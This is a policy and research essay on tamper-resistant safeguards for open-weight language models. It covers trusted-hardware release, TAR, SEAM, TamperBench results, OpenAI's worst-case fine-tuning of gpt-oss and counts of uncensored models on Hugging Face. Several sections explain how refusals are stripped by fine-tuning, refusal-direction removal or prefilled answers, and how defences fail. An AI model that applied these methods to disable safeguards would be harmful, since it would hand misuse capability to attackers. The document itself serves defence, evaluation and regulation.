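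A rule that open models must stay behind the leading closed model sets no upper limit on danger, because whenever closed models improve, it permits a more dangerous open model a few months later. Regulators would do better to consider what the released model can do and how ready defenders are for it. Moonshot's comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions is still worth copying, because few developers have shown what their filter achieved. It would be more useful if it also included the released model's score after fine-tuning on security tasks.

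### Keeping the weights unreadable

If the dangerous ability has to stay in the model, the developer can try to stop users from changing the weights. It can publish them as an encrypted file, which is useless without the key. But a model can't run while its weights are encrypted with ordinary methods, so something has to decrypt them, and the protection depends on where that happens.

The practical option is trusted hardware, meaning a processor with a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip first uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. The developer's server checks the proof and sends the decryption key into the sealed area. The chip decrypts the weights there, processes the user's prompt and outputs only the answer. The approved software can also include filters and a steering step that the user can't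 switch off. This arrangement would fit the exception in engine rules for encrypted settings, as long as the developer protects the keys.

Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers, avoids the need to trust a chip. It makes each calculation far slower, which is a serious obstacle for a model with billions of weights. The answers also come out encrypted and the developer has to decrypt each one, so the user might as well send the prompt to the developer's server.

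With trusted hardware, a hospital could still keep patients' data on its own premises, which may be all it wanted from an open model. Most other benefits of open weights disappear. Users can't study the activations, look for backdoors in the weights, compress the model to fit a smaller machine or adapt it to a neglected language. The developer could offer fine-tuning inside the sealed area, but it would have to control the training data, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Users also depend on the developer to keep supplying keys.

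Such a model is closer to a closed model that runs on the customer's premises than to an open-weight model in the usual sense. Anyone can download the file, but only people with approved chips can run it, and only the developer can change it. This may still be a good way to release a model that is too dangerous to publish in full, provided the developer doesn't call it open.

Requiring approved hardware excludes more people from using small models than large ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so its users already need data-centre machines and could plausibly get approved ones. Small models such as gpt-oss-20b are popular because they run on ordinary computers, few of which have a suitable chip.

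The main weakness of trusted hardware is that one successful attack defeats the protection for everyone. The machine's owner can examine the chip for as long as they like, with whatever equipment they can get, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted hardware this way. The developer can stop issuing keys to a compromised chip, but by then someone may have posted a readable copy of the weights. Trusted hardware is therefore much better suited to customers the developer has vetted than to anonymous downloads.

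### Training a model to resist retraining

A developer who does publish readable weights can prepare the model for the fine-tuning it expects. Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, does this by rehearsal. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe the method. In each round, the software simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run and measures how far the result still prefers refusals to harmful answers. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR minimises

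$$\text{average over attacks of } L_{\text{refusal}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{harmless}}(\theta) .$$

The last term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests, and its activations while it writes them, close to those of the original model. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Researchers call this approach meta-learning because it shapes how the model will respond to later training.

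TAR takes a lot of compute because every round includes a small training run. Kuo and colleagues simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, whereas the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* lasted 10,000 steps. A model trained to withstand simulated attacks can still fail against a longer or different one. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was compute-intensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing worse.

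### Models that degrade when altered

Kuo and colleagues also describe SEAM, which causes harmful fine-tuning to damage the model. It resembles an engine derate, which cuts power when someone alters an emission control, except that SEAM has no separate switch and the fine-tuning itself causes the damage.

Training computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the other way. SEAM arranges the weights so that the gradient for harmful answers, $g_{\text{harm}}$, points against the gradient for ordinary ones, $g_{\text{ord}}$. It does this by minimising the cosine between them. After one harmful training step of size $\eta$, the error on ordinary tasks changes by approximately

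$$-\eta\; g_{\text{harm}} \cdot g_{\text{ord}} .$$

For example, a model might have only two weights, a harmful gradient of (3, 4) and a step size of 0.01. If the ordinary gradient is (4, −3), at right angles to the harmful one, their dot product is zero and the error on ordinary tasks stays the same. If SEAM has turned the ordinary gradient to (−3, −4), the dot product is −25 and the error rises by 0.25. Over many steps, the attacker gets a model that complies with harmful requests but can no longer answer them well.

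The trap works only if the attacker trains the model. Kuo and colleagues tried two simple attacks that involve no training. One removes the refusal direction, and the other starts the model's answer with a few agreeable words for it to continue. Across models and test sets, these raised the attack success rate against TAR and SEAM from mostly under 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model protected with SEAM answered most of the harmful requests in all three test sets after its refusal direction was removed. TAR generally resisted the attacks better. In these rates, a request counts as answered if any of many variants of the attack worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

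Kuo and colleagues attribute the result to what the model already knows. TAR and SEAM are both built on the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful, but a chat model has usually picked up plenty of harmful knowledge in pretraining and only needs to stop refusing. Kuo and colleagues propose also removing the refusal direction during training, much as ReFAT does. This lowered the success of the simple attacks by 10 to 20 percent, but many of them still worked.

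The protection also has drawbacks for honest users. Kuo and colleagues found that the safeguards generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. A self-degrading model could also be risky to adapt for legitimate work that resembles the harmful examples. A security firm that fine-tunes one on reports of software flaws might trigger the same degradation as a criminal would, and poor results would be the only warning.

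### Slowing down retraining

Convergence-rate methods aim to make retraining slow, by exploiting a limit on how fast training can go. The size of each step has to suit the direction in which the error curves most sharply, or training becomes unstable. In flatter directions the same step makes very little progress. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the sharpest curvature and $\lambda_{\min}$ the flattest one that matters for the task. With the simplest training method and a step size of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weights along the flat direction by $1 - \lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}$, so that

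$$\text{steps needed to halve the error} \approx 0.7 \times \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}} .$$

A ratio of 10 means about 7 steps and a ratio of 10,000 means about 7,000, so a developer who raises the ratio a thousandfold makes the attacker's training a thousand times longer. These methods are also called spectral because mathematicians call the full set of curvatures a spectrum.

The developer can raise the ratio without changing the model's answers. Multiplying one layer's weights by 100 and dividing the next layer's by 100 can cancel out when the model runs, but it makes training much more uneven across the two layers.

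An attacker who has all the weights can usually reverse a change that leaves every answer the same, also without affecting the answers. Many common training methods adjust the step size for each weight separately, which removes part of the obstacle even if the attacker never notices it. The delay in the formula applies to someone who trains in the simplest way and gives up if training is slow. It also applies to an honest user who trains that way, unless the developer can find directions that only harmful training needs.

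These methods slow down training but don't stop an attacker from editing the weights directly, which is also SEAM's main weakness. They make most sense for a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, because an attacker then has to train the model to add it. Combining them with data filtering is therefore more promising than using them to protect refusals, though the combination would need testing against attackers who know about it.

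### Choosing among them

The options differ most in which abilities they protect and how early the developer has to decide. The table lists unlearning separately from filtering because unlearning can be done later.

| Safeguard | What it protects | Cost to honest users | Can the developer add it to a finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Knowledge of a distinct field, such as hazardous biology; much less for hacking | Specialists in that field lose knowledge; others lose little | No, though later training can leave out further material |
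| Unlearning | The same kind of knowledge, until someone fine-tunes the model | Small in the *Deep Ignorance* tests | Yes |
| Trusted hardware | Every ability, until someone extracts the weights | They can't inspect or change the model, and need approved chips | Yes, if no readable copy is public |
| Resistance to retraining | Mainly refusals and missing knowledge, against attackers who train the model | Often worse answers, and possibly trouble with fine-tuning | Yes, before release |

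For biological weapons, a developer should decide on data filtering before training starts. Filtering takes very little extra compute, and there is better evidence that it resists tampering than there is for anything a developer can do later. Circuit breakers are worth adding because they cover some cases where a user supplies the text that was filtered out. The developer should still test the finished model against fine-tuning and search together, because that combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

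Moonshot's figures suggest that filtering only the later stages of training can't produce an open model that is excellent at coding but poor at writing exploits. Filtering from the start might do better, but it might also weaken the model's coding. Until someone shows otherwise, a regulator should assume that a strong open coding model is also strong at hacking, and should concentrate on when it comes out and whether defenders get it first.

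Developers are in the hardest position when they have already trained a model on unfiltered data and find that it contains too much knowledge about biological weapons. Unlearning and resistance to retraining cost little to add, but neither is reliable enough for a risk this serious. The developer can keep the model on its own servers, offer it to vetted customers on trusted hardware, or pay to train it again on filtered data.

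## Testing whether a safeguard survives tampering

A developer who has hardened a model needs to know how well its safeguards hold up when someone tries to remove them. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no test of this, and the field has no standard procedure for one. Existing tests suggest a sequence of steps for testing.

### The order of a test

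1. **Name the harm.** Help with biological weapons and help with hacking need different questions and different experts for comparison. The developer should also write down in advance which result would stop the release.
2. **State the attacker's access and budget.** For an open-weight model the access is complete. The budget covers money, skill, training data and time.
3. **Measure the unaltered model**, both for harmful answers and for general ability.
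4. **Try several kinds of alteration, and tune each one.** An attacker who fails at one setting will try another.
5. **Measure harm and remaining ability on the same altered copy.** Otherwise the tester may combine the harm score of one copy with the ability of another.
6. **Report the worst result**, along with the number of attempts behind it.

The third step can show that a model has hardly any safeguard to test. In August 2026 the safety group SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Frequent refusals hide what a model can do, so the developer has to remove them before measuring its ability.

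### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the broadest public comparison so far with *TamperBench*, a set of tools for altering models and measuring the results. They tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including circuit breakers, ReFAT and TAR.

They altered each model in nine ways. Two used ordinary, harmless fine-tuning, as a business might when adapting a model to its own work. Six used harmful training data. One of these six used data in several languages, and three trained the model to comply with jailbreak prompts. The ninth disturbed the model's activations without changing its weights. For each combination of model and alteration, software ran 40 trials to search for the most damaging settings, 7,560 in total.

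An AI judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The group also gave each altered model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. It then reported the highest harm score among the trials in which the model lost no more than 10 percent of its original MMLU-Pro score. That limit is relative, so a model that started at 45 percent could fall to 40.5 percent.

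Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of alteration, and the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. Training a model to comply with one type of jailbreak did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, but the six harmful methods differed little, with averages between 0.76 and 0.84. Disturbing the activations had a milder effect on the larger models.

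The five defences helped very little. TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended one. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader raised the figure only to 24 percent. The 10 percent limit doesn't count this loss, because it is measured from the defended model's score. A developer should therefore publish ability scores from before the defence, after the defence and after tampering.

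Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, with almost no loss of ability. After such fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35. A hospital or ministry that adapts a model should therefore test its own copy. Hossain made a similar point about public services in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, calling for governments to use firmer evidence when they assess and buy models.

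The choice of judge affects the scores a good deal. With a second judge, the average over the harmful alterations for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.85 to 0.76, and the TAR version averaged 0.41. The two judges mostly agreed on which models were easier to alter, but a regulator who set a pass mark of 0.80 would get different results depending on the judge, so any such threshold has to specify which judge to use.

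### Why a test needs a capability limit

Without a limit on lost ability, the search can select a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge left. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the highest harm score alone, Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro. Such a model can still write a confident-sounding answer that the judge scores highly, but it is unlikely to help anyone carry out an attack.

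Suppose a tester tries three alterations on one model, with the same 10 percent limit:

| Attempt | Harm score | Capability lost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 25% | No |
| B | 0.62 | 6% | Yes |
| C | 0.10 | 1% | Yes |

The figure to report is the highest harm score within the limit:

$$\text{reported harm} = \max\{\text{harm}_i : \text{loss}_i \le 10\%\} = 0.62 .$$

The average of the three is 0.51, but this is not a useful measure because an attacker keeps the copy that works and deletes the others. Averages are also easy to manipulate. If the tester added nine more weak attempts like C, the model would be just as easy to misuse and the maximum would stay at 0.62, but the average would fall to 0.20.

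The maximum can only rise as the tester makes more attempts, so a developer who stops after three will usually report a lower figure than one who makes 360, the number made on each model in TamperBench. Two results are comparable only if the testers searched about equally hard.

Attempt A still belongs in the full report. The 10 percent limit is a convention, and when Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20 percent, harm scores rose further, most noticeably in two of the smaller Qwen models. Publishing the worst score at several limits would be better, because readers could then see how much of the model's ability an attacker has to give up.

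A relative limit is also poorly suited to very capable models, because a model that loses a quarter of its ability may still be more dangerous than a weaker model that loses none. For a release decision, the altered copy's remaining ability matters more than the percentage it lost, and the tester should measure the ability that the harm requires. MMLU-Pro is a fair stand-in for general ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10 percent, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10 percent in 79 to 89 percent of cases. In the other 11 to 21 percent, the model lost general knowledge but kept most of the other skill, such as coding.

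### What the harm score leaves out

Many studies measure only whether a model refuses. By that measure, a model that answers a question about explosives with nonsense is as dangerous as one that answers correctly. TamperBench's score is better because it also counts how specific and convincing the answer is. For example, after tampering, the chat versions of the Llama models refused about as often as the versions without chat training but scored higher, apparently because they wrote better answers.

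However, a convincing answer can still be wrong, and the judge can't test the chemistry in a laboratory. A score of 0.9 for a model with 8 billion parameters shows that its refusals are gone, but not that it could help someone build a weapon. A model this small probably knows too little to be of much use, so the same score would be far more worrying for a much larger model.

Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two larger models, with 30 trials for each alteration. One kind of harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. Larger size evidently didn't protect these two models' refusals. The largest open-weight models have trillions of parameters and cost far more to fine-tune, so they could be harder to alter in practice, but these tests can't show whether they are.

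TamperBench also leaves out data filtering, and none of its nine alterations removes the refusal direction, which is one of the cheapest attacks available.

### Simple attacks on defences against fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues included that attack in their May 2026 study of TAR, SEAM and related defences. In one experiment, they attacked differently protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once by fine-tuning and once by removing the refusal direction. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. "Refusal-removal training" is a defence they developed, which simulates removing the refusal direction during training.

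| Defence | Fine-tuning | Refusal direction removed | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Refusal-removal training | 76.8 | 65.0 | 76.8 |
| TAR with refusal-removal training | 43.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |

A tester who only fine-tuned the models would rank TAR well ahead of refusal-removal training, and one who only removed the refusal direction would reverse the ranking. Each defence does best against the attack used in its training. Combining them gives the best worst-case result, but an attacker still gets answers to two-thirds of the requests.

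Removing the refusal direction also did little harm to the model's general capabilities. In another experiment, a single edit lowered the undefended model's MMLU score from 68 to 67 percent and the SEAM model's from 63 to 61.5 percent, well within a 10 percent limit. TAR had already lowered the score to 47.4 percent before any attack.

The number of attack variants a tester tries can determine whether a safeguard appears strong. Kuo and colleagues used practice requests to choose which variants to run on the SEAM model. On one set of harmful requests, the best single variant succeeded 8 percent of the time. Counting a request as answered if any of the best five variants worked raised the rate to 90 percent.

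Some of these numbers vary widely between experiments, though. The same study reports a 26 percent success rate for removing TAR's refusal direction in one experiment and 83 percent in another, using the same model and requests, presumably because the setups differed. A regulator shouldn't rely on a single run by a single group, even one that is trying to break the defence.

### Several thousand steps, or several hundred

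Researchers who propose defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples. In Casper and colleagues' reading of the literature, the most that outside testers have confirmed for defences added after initial training is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps.

The gap is probably smaller than it sounds, because one figure counts examples and the other counts training steps, each of which normally processes a batch of examples. With 16 examples per batch, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, so "thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe the same attack. Hossain and colleagues restate both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger. Tens of thousands of examples would still be well beyond what outsiders have confirmed.

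The rest of the gap comes mostly from how hard the tester tries. An author usually shows that a defence holds against an attack with fixed settings, whereas an outsider changes the settings until an attack works. Hossain and colleagues showed the effect of this with Booster, another defence against harmful fine-tuning. They tuned it against a deliberately weak attack, which was short and used mostly harmless data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster lowered the harm score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 for every version of Booster they tried.

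Training steps are a poor unit for a safety claim because they reveal little about what an attack costs. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars. Even the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* probably cost little more than $100. A developer should state how much money, skilled work and training data went into the attacks the safeguard withstood, and give the number of steps as a technical detail. Obtaining the data may be the hard part for an attacker, but Casper and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much it slows attackers down.

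The developers of a defence can also publish the defended weights for others to attack. TamperBench tested the five defended Llama models using weights that the defences' developers had released, so the failures can't be explained by testers reimplementing the defences badly.

### Worst-case testing before release

Outside tests usually come after the weights are public, when the results can no longer affect the decision to release them. Before release, a developer can remove the model's refusals and train it further in a dangerous field, as an attacker would later, and then measure what it can do. The developer assumes that the refusals will fail and checks whether the model would be too dangerous without them, so this is not a test of tamper resistance.

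OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. For the test, OpenAI used its own training methods, which were probably better than those of most attackers.

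Further training brought the refusal rate close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. The team then trained the model on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking exercises.

Testing only the released model is inadequate, as results on one set of biology questions show. The released model scored zero on questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than the human experts' baseline of about 20 percent. The altered model remained below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

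OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. For biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. Training on hacking barely improved the model's results, and no version solved any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company released it.

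The exercise also tested another of OpenAI's safeguards, which was to cut several biology datasets in the initial training roughly in half. The team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut, and found no clear difference in biology. The cut was much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which may explain why it had so little effect.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small, the software that let the model use tools was simple, and they didn't try to teach the model the biology that OpenAI had left out. They also tested a near-final version of the model instead of the released one, though they say its abilities were similar.

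METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting 9. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally but did not share them or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can see the altered model's scores but can't tell how close those scores were to a level that would have stopped the release.

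The review was also narrow. OpenAI limited it to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text. METR notes one scenario outside the assumed budget, in which a biology company retrains the model at great expense for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. A malicious user could then use them for free. A budget based on what one criminal can afford may therefore be too low.

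OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. This comparison is reasonable, but it can't be the only criterion. If every new model adds three points to the best open score, ten releases add thirty points, and each developer can truthfully say that its contribution was small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering the absolute level of danger.

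Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In a survey published in 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Among later releases, Moonshot's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closest, but it measured the effect of filtering and didn't include a version fine-tuned to be dangerous. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 after its weights were public.

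Such testing is needed more now than it was in 2025. Even an altered version of gpt-oss could do little on a simulated network that year. Kimi K3.1 Pro now matches a leading closed model from June 2026 on such tests without any tampering. OpenAI's favourable result for one model in 2025 therefore can't be used to predict what the same exercise would find today.

Part of the reason may be that nobody has to publish. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and have no obligation to release the results. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 gave federal agencies until 1 August to adopt a framework for voluntary review before release. A worst-case test would fit well into such a review. The developer would have to disclose the assumed attacker, the scores and the threshold, but it wouldn't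 have to publish the altered weights or the training method, neither of which OpenAI published.

### What engine testing adds

In addition to relying on an engine maker's own tests, EPA can order the maker to test engines from its production line at the maker's expense, under eCFR's *Selective Enforcement Auditing*. EPA can choose the engines and set any adjustable part anywhere in its physical range, taking into account how likely owners are to choose that setting. The maker may adjust or repair a chosen engine only if it does the same for every engine of that type, or if the rules or EPA allow it.

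The equivalent for AI would be a regulator who picks the tests, puts each control at its weakest setting and examines the exact file the developer plans to publish. Testing a near-final version, as OpenAI did, would not meet that standard, because late training can change how a model behaves.

Tests of models should not copy the engine audit's tolerance for failure. The audit's sampling plan starts from an acceptable failure rate of 40 percent, which can make sense for engines because air quality depends on the total emissions from thousands of trucks, and a few dirty ones matter little. With a model, one successful alteration is enough to defeat the safeguard, since anyone can copy the result. This is another reason to report the most damaging attempt and ignore the average.

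Engines must also keep meeting emission standards as they age. According to eCFR's *Criteria pollutant emission standards*, the largest truck engines must meet their limits for a "useful life" of 435,000 miles, 10 years or 22,000 hours of running, whichever comes first. The current text raises these figures to 650,000 miles, 11 years or 32,000 hours from model year 2027. The limits apply when the maker seeks its certificate, in production audits and in tests of engines already on the road. According to Trucks, Parts, Service's *EPA proposes to end DEF derates for good, scale back warranty requirements*, EPA's July 2026 proposal would postpone the longer periods until model year 2030.

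### A useful life for model weights

A vehicle's useful life is set in miles and years. Model weights don't wear out, so a safeguard's useful life would have to measure something else, which could be the effort an attacker spends, in place of miles, and the time attackers have to invent new methods, in place of age. For instance, a developer might claim that a safeguard withstands $100,000 of tampering by any method that becomes public within three years of release.

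The cost half of that claim is easier to test. The developer has to allow for cheaper computing, much as eCFR's audit rules for engines are based on emissions after expected deterioration. If the cost of an attack halved every year, an attack that cost $800,000 at release would cost $100,000 three years later. The safeguard would therefore have to withstand an $800,000 attack at release to still meet the claim after three years.

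New attack methods are much harder to allow for, because a developer can't test a safeguard against an attack that doesn't exist yet. An engine's parts wear gradually, and its maker can study the wear in advance, but a safeguard can work well for months and then fail completely on the day somebody publishes a better attack.

A regulator can look at how earlier defences have fared. Circuit breakers and ReFAT date from 2024, and both failed in TamperBench two years later. Even two years overstates their useful life, because some of the attacks that defeated them were already known when the defences were released. On that evidence, a regulator should assume that a refusal-based defence has no useful life against a capable attacker until outside testers show otherwise.

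It is more reasonable to estimate how long a safeguard will last if it relies on knowledge the model lacks. An attacker needs data and computing to restore that knowledge, and a tester can estimate the cost of both. The estimate would become outdated sooner if someone published a retrained copy of the model or a ready-made dataset.

How long a safeguard needs to last depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Knowledge of particular software flaws loses much of its value once users install the patches, so a few years might be enough. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't go out of date in the same way, and no developer can promise a safeguard that lasts as long as the danger. For that kind of knowledge, the decision to release the model should depend only on the worst-case test.

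The engine rules also suggest testing after release. A developer could commit to attacking its own published model every six months with the newest methods and reporting the results. The developer couldn't repair the copies people already have, but the results would show how long its safeguards last and give defenders some warning. They would also provide evidence for or against the developer's claims about its next model.

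## Finding and counting altered models after release

Once a model is public, its developer and regulators will want to know how many people are using altered copies. They can easily find only the copies people post online, often on the site where the developer published the original. Researchers have counted more than 10,000 of these. The counts help in judging how fast altered models spread, but nobody can turn them into a number of users.

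### Searching a hosting site

Most searches for altered models have been on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Each model there has a repository, which is a page with its files and usually a description. The most detailed recent count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), which covers repositories created between January 2024 and early March 2026.

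The researchers searched for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, including Chinese and Japanese ones. Because some altered models have uninformative names, they also collected everything from 15 accounts known to publish many of them. This gave 17,727 candidates. Using the language model GPT-5, they removed 5,367 false positives, which left 12,360 linked to the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models and 8,164 were compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The rest were 547 merges, which blend the weights of several models, and 178 harmful datasets.

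To find out what people build with these models, 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code. From 44,705 candidates, the researchers identified 1,643 applications that integrate or recommend an altered model or use one by default. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent. The researchers classed 411 applications (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous.

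Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions on the repositories against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. If GPT-5 misjudged 5 percent of the candidates, almost 900 would be in the wrong group. The trend is probably more reliable than the totals. Producers published about 89 original altered models a month until November 2025, when a new program automated most of the work, and about 338 a month after that.

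### Tracing a model's ancestry

Keywords can't identify a model as lacking safeguards if its page doesn't mention them. To find such models, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, linked each of 17,104 models, collected mostly through keyword searches, to the models and datasets it came from. They then trained a program on labelled examples to infer from these links which of the unlabelled models lacked safeguards. One model's page, for example, had no information on whether the model would refuse anything, but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material.

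The program identified 11,598 models without safeguards. It classified 99 percent of the labelled examples correctly, compared with 74 percent for keywords alone. The labels came from the models' descriptions, so these scores mainly measure agreement with what publishers wrote.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tested 84 of the models that the program had flagged, giving each one 55 harmful prompts. They concluded that all 84 lacked safeguards, although these models answered only 69 percent of the prompts on average. Models the program had classed as safe answered 23 percent.

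### Why the counts differ

The two totals are close mostly by coincidence, because the studies counted different things over different periods. In November 2026 the AI newsletter Transformer published a third figure in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

| Count | Period | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
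| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Altered models, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models that carry one of three tags for missing safeguards | More than 6,500 |

Lin and colleagues include Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had refusal training. 10a Labs counts only models whose safety behaviour somebody deliberately changed. The Transformer figure is the most recent but is lower, probably because many uploaders don't use the tags.

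All three figures are counts of repositories, and one altered model can appear in several if people publish it in different compressed formats. Of the three, 3,471 is the best figure for the number of distinct altered models, though it may also include duplicates.

Lin and colleagues also report that Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of their models, or 16.52 percent, as breaking its content policy. They based this on a "Not For All Audiences" label on the models' pages. However, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the label as a tag that can go in a repository's own description to warn people about violent or sexual content, so some uploaders may have added it themselves. The share of models that Hugging Face reviewed and objected to could therefore be much smaller than 16.52 percent.

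### Why downloads don't measure users or harm

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which comes to about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded models account for almost half of that, and Mistral-7B-v0.1 alone has nearly 20 million. The total is therefore a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed.

Many downloads don't involve a person. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They found that outdated automatic software keeps loading old models that nobody meaningfully uses. One widely used program downloads a small model every time its developers run their routine tests. To correct for this, they counted at most one download per user per day and, for many comparisons, ignored downloads of models more than a year old.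 Hugging Face's public counters don't make these corrections.

Download counts can also understate use. One person can download a model once and use it to serve thousands of customers, or share the file privately.

The number of users would still not measure harm. A security team testing its own network with an altered model and a criminal using one to write ransomware each add one download. Even the content of public applications is hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub that used models without safeguards and classed only 14 of them, about 6 percent, as malicious, all for sexual role-play or stories. The 25 percent that 10a Labs reports comes from a later, larger sample and a broader definition that includes hacking tools.

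### Copies and takedowns

According to 10a Labs, altered models stay available because people redistribute them. The people who remove safeguards are mostly not the ones who republish the results. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 percent of the producers also redistributed. Most producers published a single model. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the compressed copies. Each original had an average of 2.4 copies.

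The number of copies per model varies widely. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while other producers' models averaged about two. Some models may have no copies, and a single takedown could work for those.

A takedown has to reach every copy. Suppose a host finds each copy of an altered model with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. If there are $n$ copies, the chance that at least one survives is

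$$1 - 0.9^{\,n} .$$

With three copies the chance is 27 percent, and with ten it is 65 percent. The host can do better by following the links between repositories, because finding one copy helps it find the rest. But those links don't extend to other sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

Compressed copies also answer harmful prompts about as often as the models they came from. In Lin and colleagues' tests, they answered 68 percent of these prompts, compared with 72 percent for the versions before compression.

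10a Labs inferred from the number of copies that models would survive takedowns, but didn't check what remained after one. It could have done so when one of the three largest redistributors, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after it had collected its data. It says that copies of those models persist elsewhere but doesn't give a number. A follow-up search could show how many of the 936 are still available from someone else, which would be the best evidence yet on whether such takedowns work.

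Other kinds of model provide some direct evidence. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised an archiving effort, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given the uploaders notice of the ban, which made the archiving easier. A host that expects re-uploads should probably remove the files before announcing the removal.

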